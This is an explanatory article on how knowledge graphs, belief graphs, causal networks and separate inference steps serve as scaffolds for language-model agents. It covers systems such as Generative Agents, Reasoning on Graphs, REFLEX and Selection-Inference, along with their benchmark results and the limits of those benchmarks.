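# Knowledge Graphs and Structured Beliefs as Scaffolds for Language-Model Agents

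## What the structures are and how an agent uses them

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model observations and memory and carries out the action the model returns. The model only continues text. Whether the agent remembers earlier events or keeps the same opinions over time depends largely on what the program includes in the model's input each time and what it saves afterwards. This surrounding machinery is called a scaffold, which means any structure or procedure outside the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) that supplies the model's input or constrains or records what the agent does.

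The simplest scaffolds keep everything as ordinary text. Some researchers have tried more explicit scaffolds that use a graph of facts, a graph of beliefs, or a separate procedure for inference. They hope to build agents that contradict themselves less, make fewer mistakes, and hold opinions that can be traced to reasons. Tracing matters most in social simulation, where many artificial agents run together to study how a group of people might behave. *Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulated citizens need structured reasoning as well as plausible talk. It criticizes most such structures for being static (unchanging while the agent runs), domain-specific, or disconnected from live text generation.

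### An agent with a plain-text memory

In each turn of the agent loop, the program records what the agent perceives, retrieves relevant memories, puts both into a prompt so that the model can generate the next action, and carries out that action. The result becomes the next observation.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this loop that later social simulations copy, and the course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it. Park and colleagues put twenty-five characters in Smallville, a small game town, and gave each one a paragraph of biography. Each character has a memory stream, a timestamped list of English sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The list soon grows far too long for a prompt, so the program has to select which memories to include.

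The program chooses which memories to retrieve by adding up three scores for each one. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, a drop of about 11 percent a day. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, weights them equally, and fills the available space with the highest-scoring memories.

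Retrieval from an outside store predates these agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to a question and the program adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Whoever runs the system can update its knowledge by swapping the store, because the passages sit outside the model's weights. The memory stream applies the same idea to an agent's own past.

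Agents made poor judgements from raw memories alone. When a user asked the student Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though they only met in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, the program shows the model the latest 100 memories and has it propose three questions. The program then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. It adds these insights to the stream as new memories. With reflection, Klaus picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

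Planning deals with a different failure, in which an agent repeats what it has just done. When the program prompted the model one moment at a time, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. The model therefore drafts the whole day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can abandon the plan if something comes up.

A hundred people then ranked the characters' interview answers by how believable they were. On TrueSkill, a rating scale related to the Elo system in chess, the full design scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 with no memory. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in character scored 22.95.

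The design has no working account of how one opinion bears on another. The numbered citations behind a reflection come closest, but they record only where an insight came from. Some of the errors in Smallville seem to result from this. A character named Tom was sure that he should discuss the election with Isabella at her party but unsure whether there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Isabella rarely turned down other characters' ideas for the party, and by the end she said she was interested in English literature, which had not been part of her character. The agents do have one explicit structure, a tree of the places they have seen, which the program updates as they walk around. The tree shows where a stove is, but no similar structure shows how a character's view of the mayoral candidate relates to its other opinions.

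### One resident's view, written four ways

Suppose a resident tells an interviewer: "The street cameras probably cut crime. But I don't know whether the council keeps a public log of who watches the footage, and that bothers me. On balance I'm against them, just about." A plain-text agent would store those sentences unchanged.

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Each fact is a triple, made of a subject, a relation and an object:

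- (council, operates, street cameras)
- (police, can view, camera footage)
- (resident, opposes, street cameras)

In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) note that researchers still dispute the term's exact definition. They define a knowledge graph broadly as a graph of data used to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. Some of these graphs also contain general rules, which let a program derive facts that no one entered. For example, from "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and "all capitals are cities", a program can derive that Santiago is a city.

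The remark about crime is awkward to store this way, because entering (street cameras, reduce, crime) asserts it as a fact, and the resident may be wrong. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the latest version of the web standards body's format for triples, allows one triple to contain another. A graph can then record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is. The specification also treats a graph as a snapshot, so adding or removing a triple produces, strictly speaking, a different graph. This means a knowledge graph stays static unless a program keeps replacing it.

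Recording that the resident holds an opinion still leaves out how strongly, and what the opinion rests on. A belief graph has a place for both. Its nodes are statements that an agent accepts or rejects to some degree, and its edges describe how they bear on each other. The resident's might have these nodes:

- "The cameras cut crime": 0.70
- "The cameras threaten my privacy": 0.55
- "The council should take the cameras down": 0.53

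An edge from the privacy statement to the last statement marks support, and an edge from the crime statement marks opposition. The 0.53 is the resident's stance, which is how far an agent supports or opposes one proposition.

A causal belief network goes further. It is a belief graph whose directed edges represent what a person thinks causes what, with probabilities attached. Leave crime aside to keep the arithmetic short, and suppose the resident thinks as follows. A public log reduces worry about privacy, and worry produces opposition. An honest council is likelier to publish a log, and it is also less worrying in its own right. The resident gives even odds that the council is honest, and expects a log with probability 0.8 from an honest council and 0.2 from a dishonest one. The probability of worry depends on both:

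| | Honest council | Dishonest council |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No public log | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Finally, the resident opposes the cameras with probability 0.8 if worried and 0.2 if not. Working through the table gives an overall probability of 0.55 for worry and 0.53 for opposition, the same figures as in the belief graph, but a program can now work out what would change them. Li and colleagues, like most people who use causal graphs, allow no loops, so the graph can't represent a worry that causes distrust, which then causes more worry.

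### Seeing a log and forcing one

An agent can use the network to estimate how worried the resident would be on learning that the council publishes a log. The agent can also use the network to answer a similar but distinct question, which is how worried the resident would be if a court forced the council to publish one.

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, write the second kind of question with the do-operator. The action do(X = x) means: delete the rule that normally determines X, put X = x in its place, and leave every other rule alone. Their example is a sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. In the mathematics, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product (the bar means "given"):

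P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Turning the sprinkler on removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and fixes the sprinkler at "on" wherever else it appears. The intervention can then change only variables downstream of the sprinkler. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), forcing the flame to low changes how the meat comes out but not the position of the gas knob.

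The resident treats a log that the council published voluntarily as evidence of honesty. It raises the probability of an honest council from 0.5 to 0.8, so worry falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, and opposition to about 0.37. If a court forced the council to publish the log, it isn't evidence of honesty, so that probability stays at 0.5. Worry then falls only to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, and opposition to 0.44. Using the first calculation to predict the effect of a new disclosure law would overstate the drop in opposition by a factor of nearly two. Policy questions are usually about imposed changes like these, which is why work on simulated publics uses the do-operator.

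A short program can do that arithmetic without a language model. This program is an example of a reasoning layer, a separate step or program that performs inference instead of leaving it to one free-form model output. A reasoning layer need not involve probabilities, and it can be as simple as a second call to the same model with a narrower task.

### Where a structure attaches

The most common arrangement, and probably the easiest to build, uses the structure to supply context before the model generates anything. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang et al., 2025) describes several systems that pick out the entities in a question, follow their edges several steps through a knowledge graph, and add those paths to the prompt. An agent playing the resident could receive the triples about the council and the police in the same way. The weakness is that context informs the model's output but doesn't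 constrain it. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8 percent of questions correctly on one test set, evidently by drawing on its own weights. This is useful for answering factual questions, but less so for an agent that is supposed to stick to what one resident thinks.

A structure can also constrain what the model generates. If the model has begun a sentence about who can view the footage, a program can block every continuation except the names that the graph links to the footage. This guarantees only that the sentence agrees with the graph. If a private contractor also watches the footage but nobody entered that triple, the agent cannot mention the contractor.

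The third option keeps the belief entirely in a structure outside the model and changes it by a stated procedure. Li and colleagues propose this for interviews about surveillance cameras. A language model turns the answers into causal links and helps assemble them into a network, and probability calculations over the network then update the beliefs. In their illustration, the intervention do(Transparency = high) lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and the probability of opposition to surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2.

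Those numbers don't come from an experiment, but they show why an explicit structure is useful. Opposition falls by 0.5, while privacy concern falls by only 0.4. If transparency affected opposition only through privacy concern, opposition could not fall by more than concern does. Some of the effect must therefore take another path, presumably through crime and safety, which the same interview connects to transparency. A reader can notice this in a network within a minute or two, but would find it much harder to spot in a paragraph of fluent explanation.

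The model still has to convert speech into numbers and numbers back into speech. Either step can introduce translation error, the distortion that arises when a model turns text into structure or structure back into text. If the model reads "that bothers me" as a 0.9 when the resident meant a 0.55, the mistake will carry through to the result even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Right answers and faithful ones

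Researchers who report that a structure "works" can mean two different things. One is that the agent gets the right answer. Lewis and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Their system matched the reference answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the best model that answered from its weights alone.

The other is that the agent reproduces what a particular person believes. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) defines beliefs as what an agent considers true, and they may be false. Suppose a careful study finds that the street cameras have no effect on crime. Adding that finding to a knowledge graph helps an agent that has to answer questions about cameras, but harms one that has to answer as the resident, who has not read the study and thinks the cameras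 probably work. A causal belief network built from the interview helps the second agent and harms the first, because it preserves the resident's mistake.

A small example of the conflict occurred in Smallville, where a character named Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. That book was written by the economist of the same name.

The believability ratings from Smallville do not measure how well an agent reproduces a real person. Raters watched a replay of a character's life, then judged whether an answer suited that character. Characters such as Klaus and Isabella were invented, so the agents' answers could not be checked against a real person's answers to the same interview.

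## Answering questions from a fixed knowledge graph: Reasoning on Graphs

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that connects a language model to a knowledge graph of public facts to answer questions such as "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?" In this task, called knowledge graph question answering, a program receives a question in ordinary English and has to return the entities in the graph that answer it. Each test question comes with a list of accepted answers, so it is fairly easy to measure whether the graph helps.

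### From question to path to answer

Freebase, the knowledge graph that Luo and colleagues used, has about 126 million triples, far too many to fit in a prompt. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) therefore has the model guess a relation path to the answer before the program looks anything up. A relation path is a sequence of relation names with no entities in it, such as "child of, then has son". Relations change less often than entities do. If Justin Bieber gains another brother, the same path finds him once someone adds the new triples.

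One of the test questions asks: "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" RoG handles it like this:

1. The model writes its three most probable relation paths. One is "first-level division of", then "form of government".
2. A search program starts at the entity Northern District and follows only edges that match the next relation on the path. The first leads to Israel and the second to "Parliamentary system".
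3. The program puts every complete route it has found into a new prompt with the question. The same model reads them and answers "Parliamentary system", citing both steps.

Without the graph, ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country was meant. Luo and colleagues count this as a lack of knowledge, though the request seems reasonable. The ambiguity didn't arise for RoG, because it starts with the names in the question already linked to the right entities in the graph.

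### What the training rewards

An ordinary language model doesn't know Freebase's relation names, so it has to learn them. Training aims to raise the probability of the correct answer a, given the question q and the graph G, summed over relation paths z:

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q)

The factor P(z | q) is the planning step, and P(a | q, z, G) is the answering step. There are too many possible paths to sum over, and nobody has labelled the right ones. Luo and colleagues use a standard workaround, which is to maximize a lower bound instead:

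log P(a | q, G) ≥ E_Q[log P(a | q, z, G)] − KL(Q ‖ P(z | q))

Here Q approximates the distribution of good paths, E_Q is an average over paths drawn from Q, and KL measures how far the model's own plans are from Q. Reasoning on Graphs builds Q by finding the shortest paths in the graph between the question's entity and the known answer, and giving each one equal probability. The bound then reduces to two ordinary training tasks: writing those paths given the question, and writing the answer given the question and the retrieved paths. A single small model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, learns both.

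The shortest path from a question to its answer may not explain why the answer is correct. If someone died in the town where they were born, "place of birth" and "place of death" are equally short paths to that town, so RoG is trained to treat both as good plans for a question about where the person died. This may be why RoG's third suggestion for finding where Edgar Allan Poe died is his place of birth.

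### The results in 2023

Luo and colleagues tested RoG on two question sets built on Freebase, which they first cut down to the 8.3 million triples within reach of the questions' entities. WebQSP has 1,628 test questions that need at most two steps, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,531 that need up to four. The researchers compared RoG with 21 other methods, including UniKGQA, a leading earlier system that combines retrieval and reasoning in one model.

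Hits@1 is the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer is correct. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the system found).

| System | WebQSP Hits@1 | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hits@1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| UniKGQA | 77.2 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| RoG without planning | – | 49.7 | – | 33.8 |
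| RoG with random paths | – | 35.2 | – | 37.6 |
| ChatGPT, no graph | 66.8 | – | 39.9 | – |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B, no graph | 64.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| The same, trained on the questions | 73.9 | – | 53.5 | – |

Without the planning step, the search has no path to follow and retrieves nothing from the graph, and F1 falls by more than 20 points on both WebQSP and CWQ. Random paths scored lower than no planning on WebQSP but about four points higher on CWQ, although Luo and colleagues write that they do worse than no planning. Without the final reading step, the program returned every entity at the end of a retrieved path, and fewer than one in five of its answers on CWQ were correct.

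On CWQ, RoG beats the untrained LLaMA2 by 28 points, but training the same model on the question sets without any graph gains 19 of those points. On WebQSP, the graph accounts for a bit over half of the improvement. A separate test provides better evidence for the graph. Giving ChatGPT RoG's retrieved paths, with no extra training, raised its score from 66.8 to 81.5 on WebQSP and from 39.9 to 52.7 on CWQ.

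### Several rounds of tools instead of one plan

A relation path can't count, compare dates or intersect two lists, so RoG leaves such conditions to the model's final reading. *KG-Agent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a model of the same size tools for these operations. Some fetch relations and entities, some count, intersect or check conditions, and two use other trained models to find relevant relations and to tell apart entities with similar names. In each round, the model picks a tool, a program runs it, and the result goes into a memory that the model reads before choosing again. The loop ends when the model calls the tool that returns the final answer.

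In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the question is which of the teams Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2011 was founded most recently. The path from player to team isn't enough to answer it, because the answer also depends on the roster dates and the founding dates. KG-Agent can check both against the graph. It scored 72.2 Hits@1 and 69.8 F1 on CWQ, well above RoG, and 83.3 and 81.0 on WebQSP, where RoG scores slightly higher on Hits@1. KG-Agent was trained on about 10,000 examples.

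### How faithful the answers are

Luo and colleagues describe RoG's reasoning as faithful, meaning that the answer rests on paths that exist in the graph. One of their examples shows that such paths may not be enough to determine the answer. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT named the St. Louis Cardinals and Sportsman's Park, their stadium at the time. The paper presents this as a hallucination, but it looks more like a different reading of the question. RoG retrieved two paths, one ending at Busch Stadium and one at Roger Dean Stadium, and correctly chose Busch. But both paths use exactly the same relations, so they give no reason to prefer either stadium, and the model presumably chose from memory.

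In another example, the question is what time zone Louisiana is in. RoG's answer, Central Time, is correct, but its explanation doesn't support it. The explanation places Louisiana in Alexandria, Alexandria in the United States, and the United States in the Central Time Zone. In fact, Alexandria is a city in Louisiana, and the United States spans several time zones.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tried to measure the problem. Their score gives an answer 1 if it comes entirely from operations on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates and the model picks among them using knowledge from its training, and 0 if the answer comes from that knowledge alone. With GPT-4.1-mini, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, two agents that explore a graph entity by entity, averaged 0.30 and 0.37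 on CWQ. The paper's own system reached 0.69 by also turning conditions such as "American directors" into graph queries, whereas the other agents rely on the model's training for each director's nationality. The paper does not score RoG. Its final step has a model choose from retrieved paths, so a typical answer would probably score 0.5.

The score records which stage of the program produced the answer, so it can't reveal when a model ignores the right path in its prompt. A robustness test in *S-Path-RAG* (2026) gives an indirect hint that this happens. The test replaced between 20 and 80 percent of the correct starting entities with wrong but plausible ones, and RoG still kept about 80 percent of its F1. That loss is surprisingly small if RoG's answers come from paths that begin at those entities. The search may sometimes have succeeded from a second entity in the question, but the model's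 memory seems the more likely explanation.

### When the graph lacks the fact

RoG's search needs every edge on the path. If the graph doesn't include the fact that the Northern District is part of Israel, the search fails at the first step, however good the plan is. KG-Agent has the same weakness, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the graph contains the answer.

Real graphs have many gaps. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) lists some of the causes: extraction errors, ambiguous names, thin coverage of obscure subjects, and changes in the world after the graph is built.

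The effect of missing facts depends heavily on which ones are missing. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts, and deleted up to 30 percent of those facts in four ways. Deleting facts close to the answer lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points for all 13 systems. Deleting facts around the entity named in the question did little harm, and one older system improved by 24 points, presumably because fewer distracting facts remained.

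In the same experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.3 when the complete facts were pasted into its prompt. Three agents that used the same model to explore the facts step by step scored between 79.5 and 81.7. This suggests that the extra steps slightly lower performance when the model can be given the right facts directly. These graphs were small enough to paste into a prompt, but Freebase is not, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the agents search a large graph.

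El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, try to repair broken paths. Their program works out which relations entities of a given type usually have, then uses a learned numerical representation of the graph to propose candidates for the missing entity. A language model chooses among them. Because the method improved results with several models, El Khatib and Difallah conclude that a stronger model alone doesn't make up for missing evidence. However, part of a repaired path is an educated guess, so readers can't treat the whole path as a record of known facts.

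### Errors in the question sets

The scores above also depend on the answer keys, which are poor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and judged only 52 percent of the WebQSP answers and 49 percent of the CWQ answers to be correct. One answer key gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and another names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Other keys list only some of the valid answers.

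These errors don't affect all systems equally. The answer keys are based on Freebase, the same graph that the systems search, and Freebase closed in 2016. A system that looks up Peru's president in an old graph can match the old key, while a model that names the current president gets no credit. Training on the same question sets probably also helps a system learn their quirks. Some of graph systems' advantage on WebQSP and CWQ may therefore come from agreement with Freebase rather than accuracy about the world.

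Zhang and colleagues built a replacement from Wikidata, a graph that volunteers still update. A language model writes each question from a small set of facts, and the question is kept only if a database query returns the same answer. In a manual check, 289 of 300 questions were correct. The table gives accuracy on the new test, where a second model accepted answers worded differently from the key.

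| Model | Evidence it received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 12.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, trained as RoG | paths found by RoG | 27.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | the exact supporting facts | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | none | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | facts found by Plan-on-Graph | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | the exact supporting facts | 84.9 |

RoG more than doubled its base model's accuracy but still scored far below GPT-4.1 with no graph. The best graph system added six points to GPT-4o's score. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later system, built by several of RoG's developers, because earlier methods had trouble retrieving accurately from large graphs. That system added about five points. Giving GPT-4o the exact facts added more than thirty. Better retrieval would probably add less than that, since the exact facts contain the answer and little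 else, but the gap still shows that the main weakness is in finding the right part of the graph.

On WebQSP, GPT-4.1-mini scored 47.7 F1 without a graph in Liu and colleagues' tests and about 64 with Plan-on-Graph. The gain of 16 points is nearly three times what the same method gave GPT-4o on the Wikidata questions. The weaker model and the old answer key may each explain some of the difference.

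Newer models have presumably memorized more public facts than GPT-4o, so a graph of public facts would add less. However, Liu and colleagues found that their system's lead on questions with explicit conditions grew when they switched to the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. A graph of facts that aren't in any model's training data, such as a company's records, should remain useful either way.

### Why the design stays in its domain

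RoG reads its graph and never writes to it. An engineer can correct a triple between runs and the next answer will reflect the change, but nothing that happens during a conversation reaches the graph. (Some later systems do update a graph as the agent runs.)

The relation names restrict RoG more tightly, because its planner learned them in training. The cut-down Freebase has 7,058 of them. To move RoG to a graph of films with nine relations, Luo and colleagues trained it for another two hours on 1,000 new questions. This extra training is short, but it requires questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues report that when training examples are scarce, Pangu, another system trained on a particular graph, performs much worse. Its F1 on a third Freebase question set falls from 81.7 with full training to 56.3 with ten examples.

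Some questions can't be answered by any path in a graph of facts. Zhang and colleagues list an example from WebQSP, "What inspired Michael Jackson to become a singer?" Most questions about what people think and why are of this kind.

If an engineer loaded the street-camera triples into RoG and trained it on their relations, it could find out who can view the footage. It could also report that the resident opposes the cameras, if someone had entered that triple. But it could not work out whether the resident would still oppose them after the council published a log, because the triples don't include the strength of that opposition or the reasons for it.

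## Belief graphs and separate inference steps: REFLEX and Selection-Inference

Li and colleagues' position paper cites two other systems alongside RoG, neither of which needs an external knowledge graph. REFLEX builds a belief graph from a language model's own answers and removes the contradictions. Selection-Inference splits reasoning into separate model calls, one to choose premises and one to draw a conclusion. Both predate today's reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering and may already do some of what these systems added.

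### Building a graph from a model's own answers

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model that contradicts itself. When asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, the model answers yes both times, with more confidence about spiders. In this paper, a model "believing" a statement means only that it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true.

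REFLEX collects beliefs of this kind for every option in a multiple-choice question:

1. A program turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. The model writes premises that would together imply the statement, here "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. The model then judges whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the statement. Its confidence in each judgement becomes a number between 0 and 1.
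4. The program repeats this for the premises, down to a fixed depth. It also does the same for the negation of each statement, so the graph contains reasons against an option as well as reasons for it.

Rules connect the statements. Some are implications from premises to a conclusion. Others are constraints that exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true, or that only one option should be the answer. The graph for a single question has more than 350 nodes on average.

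### The cheapest repair

A solver then searches for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost. Changing a label costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs as much as the confidence in the rule. Take three beliefs about the street cameras:

- A, "nobody can check who watches the footage", at 0.9
- "if A, then C", at 0.8, where C is "the cameras threaten privacy"
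- "not C", at 0.6

These can't all be right. A and C can each be true or false, which leaves four possibilities:

| A | C | What the repair gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | "not C" | 0.6 |
| true | false | the rule | 0.8 |
| false | false | A | 0.9 |
| false | true | A and "not C" | 1.5 |

The repair with the lowest total penalty drops "not C", so the system now labels "the cameras threaten privacy" as true. A graph with hundreds of nodes has too many combinations of labels to list, so REFLEX uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the labels for which the violated constraints have the smallest total weight. REFLEX then deletes any rule that the new labels still break.

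The repair doesn't show how close the decision was. Kassner and colleagues also give the graph a probabilistic reading, in which each row's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its penalty. This gives the four rows probabilities of about 0.34, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.14. C is true in the top and bottom rows, so its probability is about 0.47. The lowest-penalty repair therefore accepts C even though C is slightly more likely to be false by these numbers. This may not matter much for REFLEX, which only needs to pick an answer, but it would matter for an agent whose stance is supposed to be a matter of degree.

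### More consistent, about as accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions that usually take some inference to answer. The underlying model was Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters and was already trained to write and judge explanations of this kind. Consistency here is the percentage of rules whose conclusion the system accepts, counting only rules whose premises it accepts.

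| Question set | Test questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed. The largest change in accuracy was one point on OBQA, or five questions. The rise in consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the solver is designed to avoid breaking rules and the score counts broken rules. The more informative result is probably that so much relabelling did not reduce accuracy.

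The researchers also withheld one kind of rule at a time from the solver. Removing the negation rules lowered consistency the most, from 96.1 to 90.4 on EntailmentBank's development questions. This suggests that much of the inconsistency was fairly crude, with the model giving the same verdict on a sentence and its opposite.

REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so a reader can follow the reasoning from premises to answer and know that the system used it. Kassner and colleagues call the explanation faithful in this sense, but make no claim about what goes on inside the model. They didn't study whether users find the graphs helpful.

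The graph lasts for only one question. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping it across questions as future work, and *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar method. A program translates each new answer into logic and adds it to a running set of commitments. A solver then checks whether the commitments can all be true together and, if they can't, identifies a group that conflicts. An agent in a long interview could use this to notice that its tenth answer contradicts its second.

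### One call to choose premises, another to conclude

REFLEX checks statements after the model has made them, while *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) limits what the model can see as it reasons. Creswell and colleagues had found that DeepMind's Gopher models handled single logical steps fairly well but did badly when a problem needed several. Even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6 points above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks.

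In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The facts supplied include that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white, along with irrelevant facts about other animals. The selection call picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white". The inference call receives those two sentences, but not the question, and outputs that lions are white. The program adds this rule to the facts and starts again. In the next round, the selection call picks the new rule and "Greg is a lion", and the inference call outputs that Greg is white.

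In the selection call, the model scores each sentence in the list and the program takes the highest-scoring one, repeating this until it has enough premises. When the researchers let the model write its selection freely instead, it often made up facts.

Creswell and colleagues call the resulting trace causal because each conclusion depends on the sentences selected just before it. This sense of the word is unrelated to causal belief networks. In chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, the model writes its reasoning and answer together, and the reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. Separating selection from inference doesn't make each inference valid, though. The conclusion "Lions are white", for example, rests on a single lion. The system adds each new conclusion to the facts without checking it, so later steps can build on a mistake. The loop also runs for a fixed number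 of rounds because the system can't detect when it has finished.

The tests covered ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, a collection of very simple stories and puzzles, and five from ProofWriter, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules in up to five steps. Every method's prompt included five worked examples.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model (%) | 280-billion-parameter model (%) |
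|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94 | 31.19 |
| Chain of thought | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | – |

The small model with Selection-Inference beat a model forty times its size. But its score of 2.94 percent without the scaffold is misleading, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected wording. The same model scored 57.31 percent without the scaffold when it could choose from a list of options, although guesses are also more likely to be right in that format. Chain of thought is a fairer comparison, and Selection-Inference beat it by about 17 points.

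Further training showed that selection is harder than inference. Creswell and colleagues trained one copy of the small model to select and another to infer, which raised the score on ProofWriter from 57.93 to 78.95 percent. The inference copy was more than 99 percent accurate after only 300 training steps, while the selection copy trained for 40,000 steps and still did worse on problems with longer proofs. RoG's main weakness was also that it had more trouble finding the right facts than using them.

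### Programs that calculate the probabilities

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) sought answers with probabilities, rather than the true and false labels of a REFLEX graph or the final sentence of a Selection-Inference trace. They use Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to translate English into probabilistic programs in a language called Church. Each program describes how a situation could arise and includes random choices, so running it many times shows how often each outcome occurs.

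Their main example is a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote the basic program themselves. It gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a random tendency to be lazy in some matches. Codex then translates statements such as "Josh won against Lio" into conditions, and questions about future matches into queries. Church simulates tournaments, discards those that break a condition, and answers the query from the rest.

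Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. In 1,000 simulations that fit these results, a newcomer called Gabe beats Josh 23.9 percent of the time. The speaker then reports that Gabe has beaten Josh. If the speaker adds that Josh is often lazy, the estimate of Gabe's strength goes down, because laziness could explain the result. If the speaker instead says Josh is rarely lazy, the estimate goes up. These changes follow from how the program generates matches, so no one has to write a rule saying that beating a lazy opponent is less impressive.

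The translation is the weak point. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9. About 31 percent of players would be expected to pass the strength threshold before any results come in. Wong and colleagues accept that such thresholds are arbitrary. Their paper gives worked examples but no benchmark showing how often the translations go wrong.

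It also leaves most of the examples tied to a program that someone wrote in advance. The tug-of-war program, for example, cannot represent a player drinking an energy drink. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore have the language model write the entire program anew for each situation. The model first describes the relevant background knowledge in English, then lists what depends on what, and finally writes the code.

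They compared the programs' answers with people's judgements about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. In the last of three experiments, 20 participants made up extra details, such as an energy drink or a pulled shoulder muscle, and another 20 judged the results. The programs matched people's judgements better than Llama-3.1-70B did on its own, although the same model had written the programs. The gap was widest when the extra details were included. On the biathlon, the programs and the model alone did about equally well.

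One apparent reason is that the model on its own gave too much weight to a single upset. If a fast runner lost once to a slow one, the model sometimes switched to rating the slow runner as faster, despite all the other races. But many of the programs failed to carry a shoulder injury over into later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for reasoning about time.

These experiments measure resemblance to people, while the others in this section measure correct answers. Resemblance is closer to what social simulation needs, but here it is resemblance to a group. In the first two experiments the programs' judgements varied less than people's did, so the results don't show that such a program could simulate a particular resident.

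### Beliefs that agree and are wrong

One of REFLEX's failures was on a question about which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, where the expected answer is mountain glaciers. The model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas always could. But it strongly accepted two false premises, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Because these premises together imply the rejected statement, the repair with the lowest penalty was to change the model's correct belief about river deltas.

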